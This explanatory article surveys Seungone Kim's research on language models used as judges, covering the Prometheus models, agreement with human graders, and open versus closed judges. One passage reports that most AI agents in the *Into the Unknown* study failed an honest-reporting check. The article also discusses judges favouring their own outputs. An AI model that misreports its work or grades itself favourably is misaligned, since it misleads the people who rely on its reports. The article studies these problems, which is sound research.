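# Seungone Kim on the reliability and limits of language models as judges

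## What is a language-model judge, and what has Seungone Kim done with them?

A language-model judge, also called an evaluator model, is a language model used to grade or compare the outputs of language models. It takes in a question, an answer and usually some grading instructions, and produces a score or a choice, often with written reasons. Developers use judges to compare versions of a model during development, and researchers use them to run tests that would otherwise need many human graders.

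Seungone Kim, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on such judges since 2023. Kim's best-known papers on the subject are *Prometheus*, by Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), and *Prometheus 2*, by Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024). For both papers, Kim and colleagues trained open models, whose weights anyone can download and run, to act as judges. Most researchers then used GPT-4 for this, a closed model that OpenAI offers only through its own service.

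### Why free-form answers are hard to grade

An explanation or a letter can't be marked against an answer key like a multiple-choice test, because many different texts can be equally good. Researchers long relied instead on comparing the output with a reference answer written in advance. BLEU, which Kishore Papineni and colleagues devised in 2002 for machine translation, and ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin devised in 2004 for summaries, both measure how many words and short word sequences the two texts share. These measures are quick and repeatable, but as Kim and colleagues note in *Prometheus 2*, they produce false negatives, giving poor scores to good answers that use different words. They can also give a good score to an unsuitable answer. A textbook account of photosynthesis and a version for children will both contain "sunlight", "water" and "carbon dioxide", so counting shared words gives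 little sign of which one a twelve-year-old could follow.

People can tell the difference, but using them is slow and expensive. For the human evaluation in *Prometheus*, Kim and colleagues paid nine annotators $50 each to spend at least three hours on 45 answers apiece. That is about four minutes and $1.11 per answer for each annotator, though the annotators also had to compare two pieces of written feedback each time. At the same rate, getting one person's opinion on each of the 2,000 responses in FLASK, a benchmark that both Prometheus papers use, would take more than 130 hours and cost about $2,200. A developer comparing several versions of a model would have to pay that for each version. Expert material takes even longer to judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) needed 469 hours from 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms taken from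 peer reviews, or more than nine minutes per criticism.

In March 2023 the makers of Vicuna, an open chatbot, announced that it was "impressing GPT-4" with 90% of ChatGPT's quality, a figure based on GPT-4's own grading. Other research groups soon built GPT-4 into their tests, and Lianmin Zheng and colleagues used the phrase "LLM-as-a-judge" in the title of a paper on the practice. By October, Kim and colleagues described grading by a model such as GPT-4 as the "de facto standard" for long answers. Early trials had found GPT-4's scores close to human ones. It could also apply users' own grading standards much better than the largest open model in the group's first experiments, which had 70 billion parameters. But Kim and colleagues objected that GPT-4 was closed, expensive and liable to change without the user's consent.

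### Two formats for a judgement

In *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues write the two common formats as functions. **Direct assessment** gives one response a score. In its barest form the judge turns an instruction *i* and a response *r* into a score *s*. The version in the Prometheus papers has more parts:

(*i*, *r*, *a*, *e*) ↦ (*v*, *s*), where *s* is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5

Here *a* is a reference answer, an example of a response that would earn a 5, and *e* is the evaluation criterion, a score rubric consisting of a sentence or so on what to look for and a description of what earns each score. The judge writes feedback *v* before it gives the score *s*. A language model generates text piece by piece, with each piece depending on what precedes it, so the feedback can affect the score only if it comes first.

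The extra inputs make grading easier. The rubric specifies what matters in an answer, which the judge would otherwise have to guess. Without a reference answer, the judge has to work out roughly what a correct answer would be as well as grade the response, and a model that cannot solve a problem is likely to grade other models' solutions poorly.

**Pairwise ranking** asks which of two responses is better:

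(*i*, *rₘ*, *rₙ*, *a*, *e*) ↦ (*v*, *s*), where *s* is *m* or *n*

The feedback now compares the two responses, and *e* contains only the criterion, since there are no score levels to describe. This definition does not allow ties.

Kim and colleagues regard direct assessment as harder than pairwise comparison, because the judge has no second response to compare against, but also as more practical, because the user need not supply one. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since five responses need five scores but ten comparisons, and twenty responses need 190. A user can rank responses by their scores but needs a rule for ties. In *Prometheus*, Kim and colleagues broke ties by running the judge again, with some randomness in its output, until one response scored higher.

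In both formats, the result can depend on the criterion. Two replies may be equally helpful, but only one may be formal enough to send to an employer. Much of Kim's early work is about judges that can apply a narrow criterion such as formality, whereas judges in earlier tests only had to pick the better answer overall.

### One answer, two judges

One example in *Prometheus* combines an instruction, a rubric and a reference answer. The instruction is to explain photosynthesis so that a middle school student could understand it. The rubric's criterion is whether a non-expert could follow the response. A response scores 1 if it has so much jargon that a non-expert can't understand any of it, 3 if it is somewhat clear but still hard to follow, and 5 if it uses no jargon. The reference answer compares plants to little chefs, leaves to solar panels and roots to straws.

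The response is drier. It opens with a "biochemical reaction", gives the chemical formulas for water, carbon dioxide and glucose, and mentions chlorophyll and chloroplasts without explaining them. GPT-4 and Prometheus both scored it 3. GPT-4's feedback criticized the technical terms and formulas, while Prometheus's feedback criticized the unexplained terms and lack of analogies. The human comparison of the two pieces of feedback was a tie.

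Both pieces of feedback contain small mistakes, so a sensible score can evidently come with partly mistaken reasons. GPT-4's feedback includes praise for the response's analogies, but the response has none. Prometheus's feedback lists "solar energy" as an unexplained term, although the response puts it in brackets right after "sunlight".

The two 3s may not be independent either. GPT-4 wrote the response, after Kim and colleagues prompted it to write answers deserving a given score, along with feedback explaining that score. Its feedback on photosynthesis ends with the exact wording they required in such cases, so its 3 was probably the score they had set in advance rather than an assessment of a finished answer. Prometheus, in turn, had learned to grade from feedback that GPT-4 wrote.

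### What it means for a judge to agree with people

One case proves little, so researchers compare a judge with human graders over many. For direct assessment the usual measure is the **Pearson correlation**, a number from −1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Take each score's distance from its own grader's average. If the judge tends to be above its average where people are above theirs, the correlation is positive; if the two sets of distances match in proportion every time, it is exactly 1. With *x* for the human scores, *y* for the judge's, and a bar for an average:

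correlation = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) ÷ √[Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²]

Suppose people and two invented judges grade the same four answers.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | |
| Judge A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Judge B | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0.8 |

The human scores average 3.5 and Judge A's average 2.5, so the scores in both rows differ from their own average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The top and bottom of the fraction both come to 5, so Judge A correlates perfectly with the human graders even though it scores every answer one point too low. Judge B scores two answers exactly right, is off by one point on the other two, and has the same average as the human graders, but its correlation is lower because it swaps the best two answers.

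Which judge is better depends on the use. Judge A is flawless for ranking several models. With a pass mark of 4, however, it wrongly fails Answer 3, while Judge B passes the same two answers that people pass. A high correlation in a paper is therefore good evidence about order and spread, but it doesn't show whether the judge is harsh or lenient. The Prometheus papers also report two rank correlations, Spearman and Kendall-Tau, which measure only order and so don't show this either.

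Pairwise ranking is measured by **accuracy**, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the response that people prefer. The four answers above make six pairs. Judge A gets all six right and Judge B gets five, or 83%, missing only the pair of Answers 3 and 4. Random guessing scores 50% when every pair has a winner, and less when people may also call a tie. On one test that allows ties, a set of human preferences from MT Bench, Kim and colleagues put random guessing at about 34%. Accuracy doesn't reflect the size of a mistake, so a wrong pick between two nearly equal answers counts the same as preferring nonsense to a good answer.

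Both measures also treat the human verdict as the standard, but human verdicts can be inconsistent. In their 2026 study of peer review, Kim and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions. In both 2014 and 2021, one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted. Kim and colleagues also make the more basic objection that two reviews can reach the same recommendation while finding entirely different faults, so matching verdicts do not show whether the criticisms are true or worth acting on. The photosynthesis feedback illustrates this on a small scale.

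Average agreement can also hide consistent errors, three of which recur in work on judges. Position bias is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears, such as first of two. Length bias is a tendency to favour a response because it is longer. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs or those of related models. Position bias between two responses cannot occur in direct assessment, because the judge is given only one, but length bias and self-preference can affect either format.

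### Kim's career and papers

Kim earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at Yonsei University in Seoul, then a master's in artificial intelligence at KAIST, a South Korean research university, from March 2023 to August 2024. In September 2024, Kim began a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon under Graham Neubig and Sean Welleck. Kim worked on the two Prometheus papers alongside internships. Kim describes the internship at NAVER AI Lab, from March to December 2023, as work on an open judge that could potentially replace GPT-4. Kim spent the first half of 2024 at LG AI Research, working on a benchmark meant to grade as finely as humans do. In a 2025 internship at Meta, Kim worked on training data for reasoning, and Kim's website lists a second internship there for May to December 2026.

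This table lists Kim's main papers on judging, from FLASK, which split a general impression of quality into 12 criteria, to RefineBench, which uses checklists to test whether models can improve their answers. The months show when each paper was first posted, according to Kim's profile on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. The last column gives the conference.

| First posted | Paper | Subject | Kim's place among the authors | Published |
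|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | FLASK | Grading by separate skills | Fifth of nine | ICLR 2024 |
| October 2023 | *Prometheus* | Open judge for direct assessment | First, equal with Jamin Shin and Yejin Cho | ICLR 2024 |
| January 2024 | Prometheus-Vision | Open judge for answers about images | Second, equal with Seongyun Lee | ACL 2024 Findings |
| May 2024 | *Prometheus 2* | Open judge for both formats | First, equal with Juyoung Suk | EMNLP 2024 |
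| June 2024 | BiGGen Bench | Test with a separate rubric for each question | First | NAACL 2025, best paper award |
| October 2024 | MM-Eval | Test of judges in many languages | Last of ten | ICLR 2026 workshop |
| March 2025 | Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute | Judges that reason at length before they grade | First, equal with Ian Wu and Jinu Lee | ACL 2026 Findings |
| April 2025 | M-Prometheus | Open judges for many languages | Fifth of eight | COLM 2025 |
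| November 2025 | RefineBench | Checklists for revised answers | Second, equal with Young-Jun Lee | ICLR 2026 |

In 2026 Kim's work on evaluation moved towards science. Kim is first author of the peer-review study, from May, which reverses the usual arrangement by having human experts grade the criticisms that AI reviewers make of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. On a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, a reviewer built on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, against 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers also repeated one another far more than the human reviewers did, and Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should supplement human reviewers, not replace them.

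*Into the Unknown*, by Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), appeared in October with Kim as second author. It tests AI agents on carrying out a piece of unpublished follow-up research and writing the paper. The judge receives the paper, code and logs, and answers a long list of specific questions that scientists have approved, whereas the Prometheus judges gave a single score out of 5. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the check for honest reporting. The judge, OpenAI's closed model GPT-6-Astra, was also one of the agents tested, and it passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, more than any other agent. Lee and colleagues analyse the judge's reliability in their appendices, but self-preference could inflate a model's results when it grades its own work.

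## Why does Kim prefer open judges to closed ones, and does the case still hold?

Kim and co-authors argue for open judges in the two Prometheus papers. In 2023 they accepted that GPT-4 graded well but objected to depending on it.

### Four objections to a closed judge

The first objection is about control. OpenAI does not disclose how GPT-4 works, so outside researchers cannot examine or improve the way it grades. Kim and colleagues add that this leaves fair evaluation in the hands of a for-profit company. A developer whose chatbot competes with ChatGPT, for example, would rely on a rival's product to grade it. In *Prometheus 2*, they focused on closed models' training data, saying that its secrecy compromised fairness and reproducibility. A closed judge may have seen a test's questions and answers in training, and nobody outside the company can check.

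Second, the owner can change a closed model without the user's agreement. Suppose a chatbot scores 3.4 in March and its successor scores 3.7 in September. If OpenAI updated GPT-4 in between, the gain may only mean that the judge became more lenient. If OpenAI has also withdrawn the old version, nobody can rerun the March test to find out.

The third objection was cost. Kim and colleagues gave the example of testing four kinds of model, each in four sizes, on 1,000 items. They estimated that these 16,000 judgements would cost over $2,000, or more than 12.5 cents each. This is about a ninth of the $1.11 per answer that they paid each human annotator, but developers repeat automatic tests far more often than human ones. Running this test weekly would cost more than $100,000 a year.

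The same paper later discusses privacy as part of its practical advice. Developers might not want to send their models' outputs to OpenAI, for instance because the model is unreleased or the outputs contain customers' data.

### How Kim and colleagues built an alternative

The open models of 2023 could not simply take GPT-4's place. Llama-2-Chat, a family of chat models from Meta, agreed poorly with GPT-4's scores, and Kim and colleagues had great difficulty getting it to state a score in a form that a program could read. They therefore used GPT-4 to produce a large set of graded examples, the Feedback Collection, in four steps:

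1. The authors wrote 50 score rubrics by hand.
2. They showed GPT-4 four of these at a time and asked it to invent a new one, then to paraphrase it. After ten rounds they had 1,000 rubrics.
3. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions that suited it, or 20,000 in all. A rubric about formality, for example, is no use for a maths problem.
4. For each instruction, GPT-4 wrote five responses, one to deserve each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score. This produced 100,000 graded responses. GPT-4 also wrote a second response worth a 5, which served as the reference answer.

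Each score appears 20,000 times so that the judge would not learn to favour one of them. Kim and colleagues also kept the responses at similar lengths across the five scores so that the judge would not learn to treat length as a sign of quality. They then trained the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat to write the feedback and the score from the rest of each example.

Kim and colleagues left out parts of Prometheus's setup one at a time to see which mattered. On Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 chat questions, the smaller Prometheus's scores had a correlation of 0.457 with GPT-4's. The correlation fell to 0.413 without the written feedback, 0.355 without the rubric and 0.349 without the reference answer. Users therefore need to supply good grading materials, which adds to the work of using an open judge.

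The first Prometheus could only do direct assessment. For pairwise ranking, Kim and colleagues reused the responses from its training data to build a second dataset, the Preference Collection. It has ten pairs for each of the 20,000 instructions, or 200,000 in total. The response with the higher existing score won each pair, and a later version of GPT-4 wrote feedback comparing the two. Five human annotators checked a sample of 200 and found that the feedback matched the stated winner in 99.5% of cases.

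The obvious next step would be to train one model on both datasets. Kim and colleagues found a better method, which was to train two copies of the same base model, one on each dataset, and then merge their weights. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output. In the simplest form of merging, each weight in the final model is a weighted average of the two corresponding weights:

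θ_final = α × θ_direct + (1 − α) × θ_pairwise

With α at 0.5, a weight that is 0.20 in one copy and 0.30 in the other becomes 0.25. The released models use a variant called DARE-Linear, which randomly discards some of the changes that training made to the base model and scales up the rest before combining them. In a comparison on the smaller model, DARE-Linear did only slightly better than plain averaging.

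The table gives the results for the larger base model, Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI. Each figure is an average over three benchmarks. The correlations are with GPT-4's scores, and the accuracies measure agreement with human choices.

| Training | Direct assessment: correlation | Pairwise ranking: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 0.541 | 74.6% |
| One format only | 0.625 | 75.4% |
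| Both formats together | 0.595 | 75.3% |
| Each format separately, then merged | 0.670 | 79.2% |

Jointly trained judges did worse at direct assessment than judges trained on that format alone, while merging improved performance on both formats. To check whether merging any two models would help, Kim and colleagues merged two direct-assessment judges built on a smaller base model, Mistral-7B. The average correlation fell from 0.539 to 0.517, so the benefit seems to come from combining the formats. They don't have a firm explanation, but their best guess is that the two tasks are similar enough to share one set of weights but different enough to interfere with each other in joint training.

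### Is the open judge independent of GPT-4?

OpenAI cannot alter or withdraw Prometheus, but GPT-4 wrote nearly all of its training data, with the 50 original rubrics as the main exception. Prometheus may have picked up GPT-4's standards for a good answer, including any biases in them. For a developer worried about GPT-4's neutrality, this is a serious weakness in the argument.

One result suggests that Prometheus learned GPT-4's patterns closely. Kim and colleagues built an in-domain test, Feedback Bench, the same way as the training data, so GPT-4 again wrote responses to fit preset scores. On the part with new rubrics, the larger Prometheus's grades had a correlation of 0.860 with the preset scores, compared with 0.743 for GPT-4 when it graded the finished responses. Kim and colleagues call it natural that a model trained on such data should do better on a similar test.

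Openness makes the dependence visible. Anyone can search the Feedback Collection for skewed grading or retrain the judge on other data, and neither is possible with GPT-4. But only the added training is open to inspection. Meta and Mistral AI published the weights of the base models without their training data, so the 2024 complaint about secret training data applies to Prometheus too. Reuse also has legal limits. Kim and colleagues released the Prometheus 2 models under a licence that allows commercial use, but the Preference Collection is meant for research and remains subject to OpenAI's terms.

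### Does a fixed model give fixed scores?

The first Prometheus paper has some evidence that version changes matter. To show how consistent GPT-4 was with itself, Kim and colleagues compared scores from its June 2023 version with a second set from the same version and with scores from the March version. On Vicuna Bench, the correlation was 0.925 between the two June sets and 0.833 between June and March. On MT Bench, another chat benchmark, it was 0.952 and 0.857. The gap was smaller on FLASK, at 0.835 and 0.785. Changing the version therefore added disagreement beyond the ordinary variation between runs.

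Ordinary variation is a problem for open judges too. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same judge can give the same response different scores. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues ran each judge three times and measured the consistency with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means the runs match exactly, and 0 means they agree no better than if the scores were shuffled among the responses. Suppose a judge gives four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5 on one run and 2, 3, 5 and 4 on the next. If disagreement is the squared gap between two scores, the average disagreement between the runs is 0.5. The average over all possible pairs of the eight scores is about 2.86, so alpha is 1 − 0.5/2.86, or about 0.83.

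| Judge | Type | Vicuna Bench | MT Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, no judge training | Open | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | Open | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | Open | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Closed | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4-1106 | Closed | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Claude-3-Opus | Closed | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

GPT-4 and Claude were more consistent than either Prometheus 2 model on every benchmark. Kim and colleagues conclude that judge training improves consistency only slightly and that the size of the base model matters more. The open judges did better in pairwise ranking, where a judge that prefers B to A and C to B should also prefer C to A. The larger Prometheus 2 model met this condition 96.8% of the time, compared with 95.7% for GPT-4.

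For the first Prometheus paper, Kim and colleagues tried removing the randomness by setting the temperature, which controls it, to zero. The judges then failed to produce meaningful feedback, so the group kept the temperature at 1.

Still, users of an open judge, unlike users of GPT-4, can keep the exact weights indefinitely and publish them with the prompt, settings and random seed. Another researcher with the same software and similar hardware should then get nearly the same scores, even ten years later. A user of a closed model can name a dated version, as Kim and colleagues did, but that helps only while the company offers that version. Freezing a judge makes the result possible to check, which was the point of the 2023 objection. It doesn't make any single score more trustworthy, and averaging several runs is still sensible.

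### Cost is now a much weaker argument

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and about 0.04 cents just under 18 months later. If the price of GPT-4-quality grading had fallen 13-fold a year since October 2023, the $2,000 evaluation would have cost about 90 cents by October 2026.

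That figure is only a rough guide. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) bases the estimate on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, none of which tests grading. The rate also varies widely with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimated decline of only 3.2-fold a year for one mathematics test, while Epoch AI, the research group that published Roodman's work, has separately found declines of 9-fold to 900-fold a year. But even at 3.2-fold a year, the bill would have dropped to about $60.

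Most university groups could now afford a closed judge as good as those of 2023. Cost can still matter for people who want the strongest current model, or who ask a judge to read whole papers and code repositories. An open judge also costs money to run, since the user has to buy or rent hardware, and the $2,000 example didn't include a comparable cost for Prometheus.

### Open and closed judges in 2026

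In 2024, Kim and colleagues wrote that open models could not evaluate well without special training, whereas closed models could follow almost any grading format if the prompt described it well. General open models have since improved enough that researchers routinely use them as judges without such training. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 of them choose between paired responses, then compared their choices with existing labels from people, AI models and benchmarks. Kimi-K3 scored highest on 11,765 test pairs, at 72.7%, with Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-27B about a point behind. Guessing would score 50%.

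The small gap matters for privacy, because a judge keeps data in-house only if the user can run it there. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi-K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would need 5.6 terabytes of memory, far more than most research groups have. Qwen3.6-27B would need about 54 gigabytes, which fits on one large graphics card. Developers who use an open model through another company's service still send their outputs to an outsider.

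Special training can still make a judge more accurate. Cao and colleagues trained the small Qwen3.5-4B on about 35,000 labelled pairs from the same sources as the test, and its accuracy rose from 63.8% to 72.9%, matching Kimi-K3, a model 700 times its size, without such training. With only 256 labels per source, however, the gain was under two points, and two of the four models became less accurate. This supports the idea behind Prometheus for people with plenty of labelled examples of their own task, but others may do as well with a good general model.

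All the judges in that study were open, so it can't show whether closed ones are better. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the two kinds by asking whether a model would be at least as good as hiring another person. At least three people label the same items, typically 50 to 100 of them. The test then leaves out one person at a time and counts how often the model comes at least as close to the remaining people's labels as that person does, and how often the reverse is true. A tie counts for both. The model beats the person if, by a statistically significant margin,

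ρ_model > ρ_person − ε

where each ρ is the share of items on which that side does at least as well. The allowance ε reflects the greater cost of human work, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers and 0.2 for experts. A model passes if it beats at least half the people.

The closed models did better overall. On eight text datasets, with no worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o passed six times, GPT-4o-mini five, Gemini-1.5-Pro four and Gemini-1.5-Flash three. The open Llama-3.1 passed three times and Mistral-7B once. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot conversations, the task most like the one Kim's judges perform. Both open models were small, and Calderon and colleagues caution in a footnote that broader claims about openness need experiments across model sizes.

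*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from November 2026, gives a more mixed picture. Omar and colleagues replaced one of three human labels with a model's and checked whether agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell. A model passed if disagreement rose by no more than 10%, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. With the most favourable prompting method for each dataset, the closed Gemini-3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets. The open Gemma-3-12B passed on 8 of 17, the same as OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Terra and one fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. Omar and colleagues tried five prompting methods on the open models and four on the closed ones, which gave the open models a slight advantage. But the largest open model had only 14 billion parameters, so the strongest open judges in *JudgeProfile* have yet to be tested this way.

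Developers who choose an open judge may therefore still give up some accuracy in return for control, privacy and evaluations that others can rerun. Kim's recent work does not always use an open judge. *Into the Unknown* uses the closed GPT-6-Astra, so the 2023 objections about control and changing versions also apply to its results.

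## How closely do Kim's open judges agree with people?

Agreement depends heavily on the test. In *Prometheus*, Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.897 between human scores and those of their 13-billion-parameter judge. GPT-4 reached 0.882, and GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper model at the time, only 0.392. On a larger benchmark the following year, the same Prometheus model had a correlation of 0.449.

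### The 45-item experiment

The 0.897 correlation comes from 45 responses, each with its own score rubric. Kim and colleagues drew them at random from Vicuna Bench, MT Bench and their in-domain test, Feedback Bench. The nine paid annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 before comparing the two pieces of feedback.

A correlation based on only 45 items is imprecise. If we treat the items as independent, the 95% confidence interval for Prometheus runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so its lead of 0.015 over GPT-4 is too small to show that it agrees with people better. Its lead over GPT-3.5 is too large to be due to chance.

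The design also favoured Prometheus in some ways. Part of the sample resembled its training data, and there were no maths or coding questions. Kim and colleagues mention this omission when they explain the result, because GPT-4 was still hard to beat on such questions. The page layout may also have drawn some annotators towards the judges' scores. Annotators had to give their own score first, but they could look ahead to the judges' feedback and scores further down the same page.

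### Why the same judge scored 0.449 on FLASK

For *Prometheus 2*, Kim and colleagues compared judges' scores with human scores on FLASK's 2,000 responses, which came from four chatbots. Prometheus-13B's agreement with the human scores was 0.449, almost the same as GPT-3.5's 0.450, so the large advantage it had in the first experiment was gone. GPT-4-1106, a newer version of GPT-4, reached 0.679.

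The two tests use different kinds of rubric. Each of the 45 items had its own narrow rubric, the kind Prometheus was trained on, while FLASK applies 12 broad rubrics, such as readability and logical correctness, to all its questions.

The range of quality probably differs as well. Feedback Bench covers every score from 1 to 5 by design. FLASK's responses are ordinary chatbot output, and Kim and colleagues found that scores in the portion they used for training were extremely skewed towards 5. A narrow range lowers the correlation even if the judge is just as accurate. Suppose a judge is always one point too high or one point too low, at random, and can go outside the scale. Its errors have a variance of 1, and

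correlation = √[variance of human scores ÷ (variance of human scores + 1)]

If the human scores are spread evenly from 1 to 5, their variance is 2 and the correlation is about 0.82. If half are 4 and half are 5, the variance is 0.25 and the correlation is about 0.45.

Range can't explain everything, though, because GPT-3.5 did no worse on FLASK than in the first experiment. The 45 items probably suited Prometheus in particular. For grading ordinary chatbot answers on broad qualities, 0.449 is the more realistic figure.

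### People preferred its feedback, even when it was wrong

Annotators in the 45-item experiment preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's 58.62% of the time and to GPT-3.5's 79.57% of the time. Kim and colleagues split the nine annotators into three groups, one for each pair of judges. Three people comparing 45 items make at most 135 choices, so the margin of error on the 58.62% is at least eight points either way, which barely rules out an even split.

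When the annotators rejected GPT-4's feedback, it was mainly for being too general or abstract, whereas they mostly rejected Prometheus's for being too critical. Neither complaint is about the accuracy of the feedback.

In this example, a man called Suresh stands facing a pole one morning after sunrise, and the pole's shadow falls exactly to his right. The user asks which way he is facing. The sun is in the east, so the shadow points west, and a man with west on his right is facing south. ChatGPT first answers west, then east.

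GPT-4's feedback gives the correct answer, south, and a score of 3 for partial understanding. Prometheus's feedback wrongly has Suresh facing west and gives a score of 1. Annotators still marked GPT-4's feedback down for being abstract. Prometheus's feedback is longer and more forceful, and an annotator who hadn't solved the puzzle could easily have missed its mistake.

The score of 1 is arguably the better score, since the response contradicts itself and ends with a wrong answer. But a developer who used Prometheus's feedback to correct the chatbot would replace one error with another. The 58.62% is evidence that people found the feedback specific and useful, but it doesn't measure whether the criticisms were true.

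### Prometheus 2 on direct assessment

Kim and colleagues tested Prometheus 2 on four direct-assessment benchmarks, but only FLASK has human scores. On the other three, they compared its scores with another model's. The table separates agreement with people from agreement with a model, with the in-domain test in the last column.

| Judge | People, on FLASK | GPT-4-1106, on FLASK | GPT-4's preset scores, on Feedback Bench |
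|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B, no judge training | 0.420 | 0.483 | 0.673 |
| Prometheus-13B | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.860 |
| Auto-J | 0.473 | 0.430 | 0.637 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 0.545 | 0.617 | 0.882 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 0.555 | 0.659 | 0.898 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 0.573 | 0.736 | 0.788 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.679 | – | 0.753 |

The in-domain column doesn't reliably predict the others. Both Prometheus 2 models beat GPT-4-1106 in that column by more than 0.12 but trail it by about as much on human scores. Agreement with GPT-4 can also be a poor sign of agreement with people. Claude-3-Opus's scores are much closer to GPT-4's than to people's, so the two closed models seem to share grading standards that human graders don't.

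Prometheus-2-8x7B agrees with human scores clearly better than the first Prometheus does, and nearly as well as Claude-3-Opus. Its correlation with human scores is moderate, at 0.555. A straight-line prediction from its scores would account for about 31% of the variation in the human scores, compared with 46% for GPT-4-1106.

Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its tables support. Kim and colleagues write that the new model halved the gap to GPT-4 on FLASK. This is nearly right if the gap is measured from Prometheus-13B, as it fell from 0.230 to 0.124, or by 46%. They call Prometheus-13B the previous best, but Auto-J, another group's open judge from 2023, had already scored higher, at 0.473. Measured from Auto-J, the gap fell by 40%.

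Kim and his colleagues also claim that the Prometheus 2 models beat the first Prometheus and Auto-J by at least 0.2 in correlation with closed models. Outside the in-domain test, the larger model leads the best of those earlier judges by 0.10 to 0.23, and the smaller model by 0.04 to 0.17. The larger model's lead exceeds 0.2 in only one of six comparisons. In correlation with people, it leads Auto-J by 0.08.

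### Choosing between two responses

Three of the four pairwise benchmarks use human choices as the standard. HHH Alignment has 221 pairs that test helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and the other two together contain several thousand pairs of chatbot answers. These figures exclude pairs that people judged to be ties.

| Judge | HHH Alignment | MT Bench human judgments | Auto-J Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
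| Mixtral-8x7B, no judge training | 77.4% | 71.4% | 73.5% |
| Auto-J | 75.6% | 69.1% | 76.6% (in-domain) |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 74.7% | 70.8% | 75.1% |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 85.5% | 72.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-1106 | 91.0% | 79.9% | 83.1% |
| Claude-3-Opus | 94.6% | 77.7% | 82.9% |

On HHH Alignment, the larger Prometheus 2 model got 12 more pairs wrong than GPT-4-1106 and 18 fewer than its base model without judge training. On MT Bench, judge training added only half a point, but it made the model easier to use. Kim and colleagues had to rerun open models without this training until they gave a verdict in the required format, and admit that this would be impractical for regular use.

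The MT Bench result also contradicts the claim that Prometheus 2 at least halved the gap between open judges and closed models on tests outside their training data. Auto-J was 10.8 points behind GPT-4-1106 on MT Bench and Prometheus-2-8x7B was 7.9 points behind, so the gap shrank by only about a quarter.

The larger model was also less accurate when it scored two responses separately than when it compared them directly. When Kim and colleagues used separate scores and counted the higher one as the model's choice, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.7% on MT Bench and from 80.0% to 66.5% on Auto-J Eval. GPT-4-1106's accuracy fell even further on both. This is partly because two responses often get the same score on a five-point scale, and ties counted as misses. Direct comparison therefore suits a developer who only needs to know which of two responses is better.

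### The BiGGen Bench

The widest comparison between Kim's judges and people comes from *The BiGGen Bench* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025), which won a best paper award at NAACL 2025, a conference on language technology. The paper tested 103 language models on 765 questions covering nine capabilities, including planning, safety and the use of software tools. The authors and ten native speakers of other languages wrote about half of the questions. GPT-4 wrote the rest from those examples, and the authors checked the questions it wrote.

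Every question has a reference answer and its own rubric. One question comes from a user who wears size 230 sneakers and asks whether size 230 dress shoes should fit. Its rubric is whether the response explains that sizes differ between brands and styles, and that a sneaker size doesn't guarantee the same fit in dress shoes. With a general helpfulness rubric, a judge might reward a friendly answer that misses this.

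Five judges graded the 103 models. To check the judges, human graders scored about 3,200 responses from a few of the models. The table gives each judge's correlation with the human scores. "Grounding" means sticking to the given instructions and context, and "theory of mind" means working out what other people believe, intend or feel.

| Judge | Average | Best capability | Worst capability |
|---|---|---|---|
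| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 0.471 | Planning, 0.607 | Theory of mind, 0.371 |
| Prometheus-2-BGB-8x7B | 0.577 | Safety, 0.691 | Theory of mind and tool use, 0.441 |
| Claude-3-Opus | 0.578 | Grounding, 0.694 | Tool use, 0.446 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.597 | Grounding, 0.683 | Theory of mind, 0.420 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (April 2024) | 0.623 | Grounding, 0.718 | Theory of mind, 0.478 |

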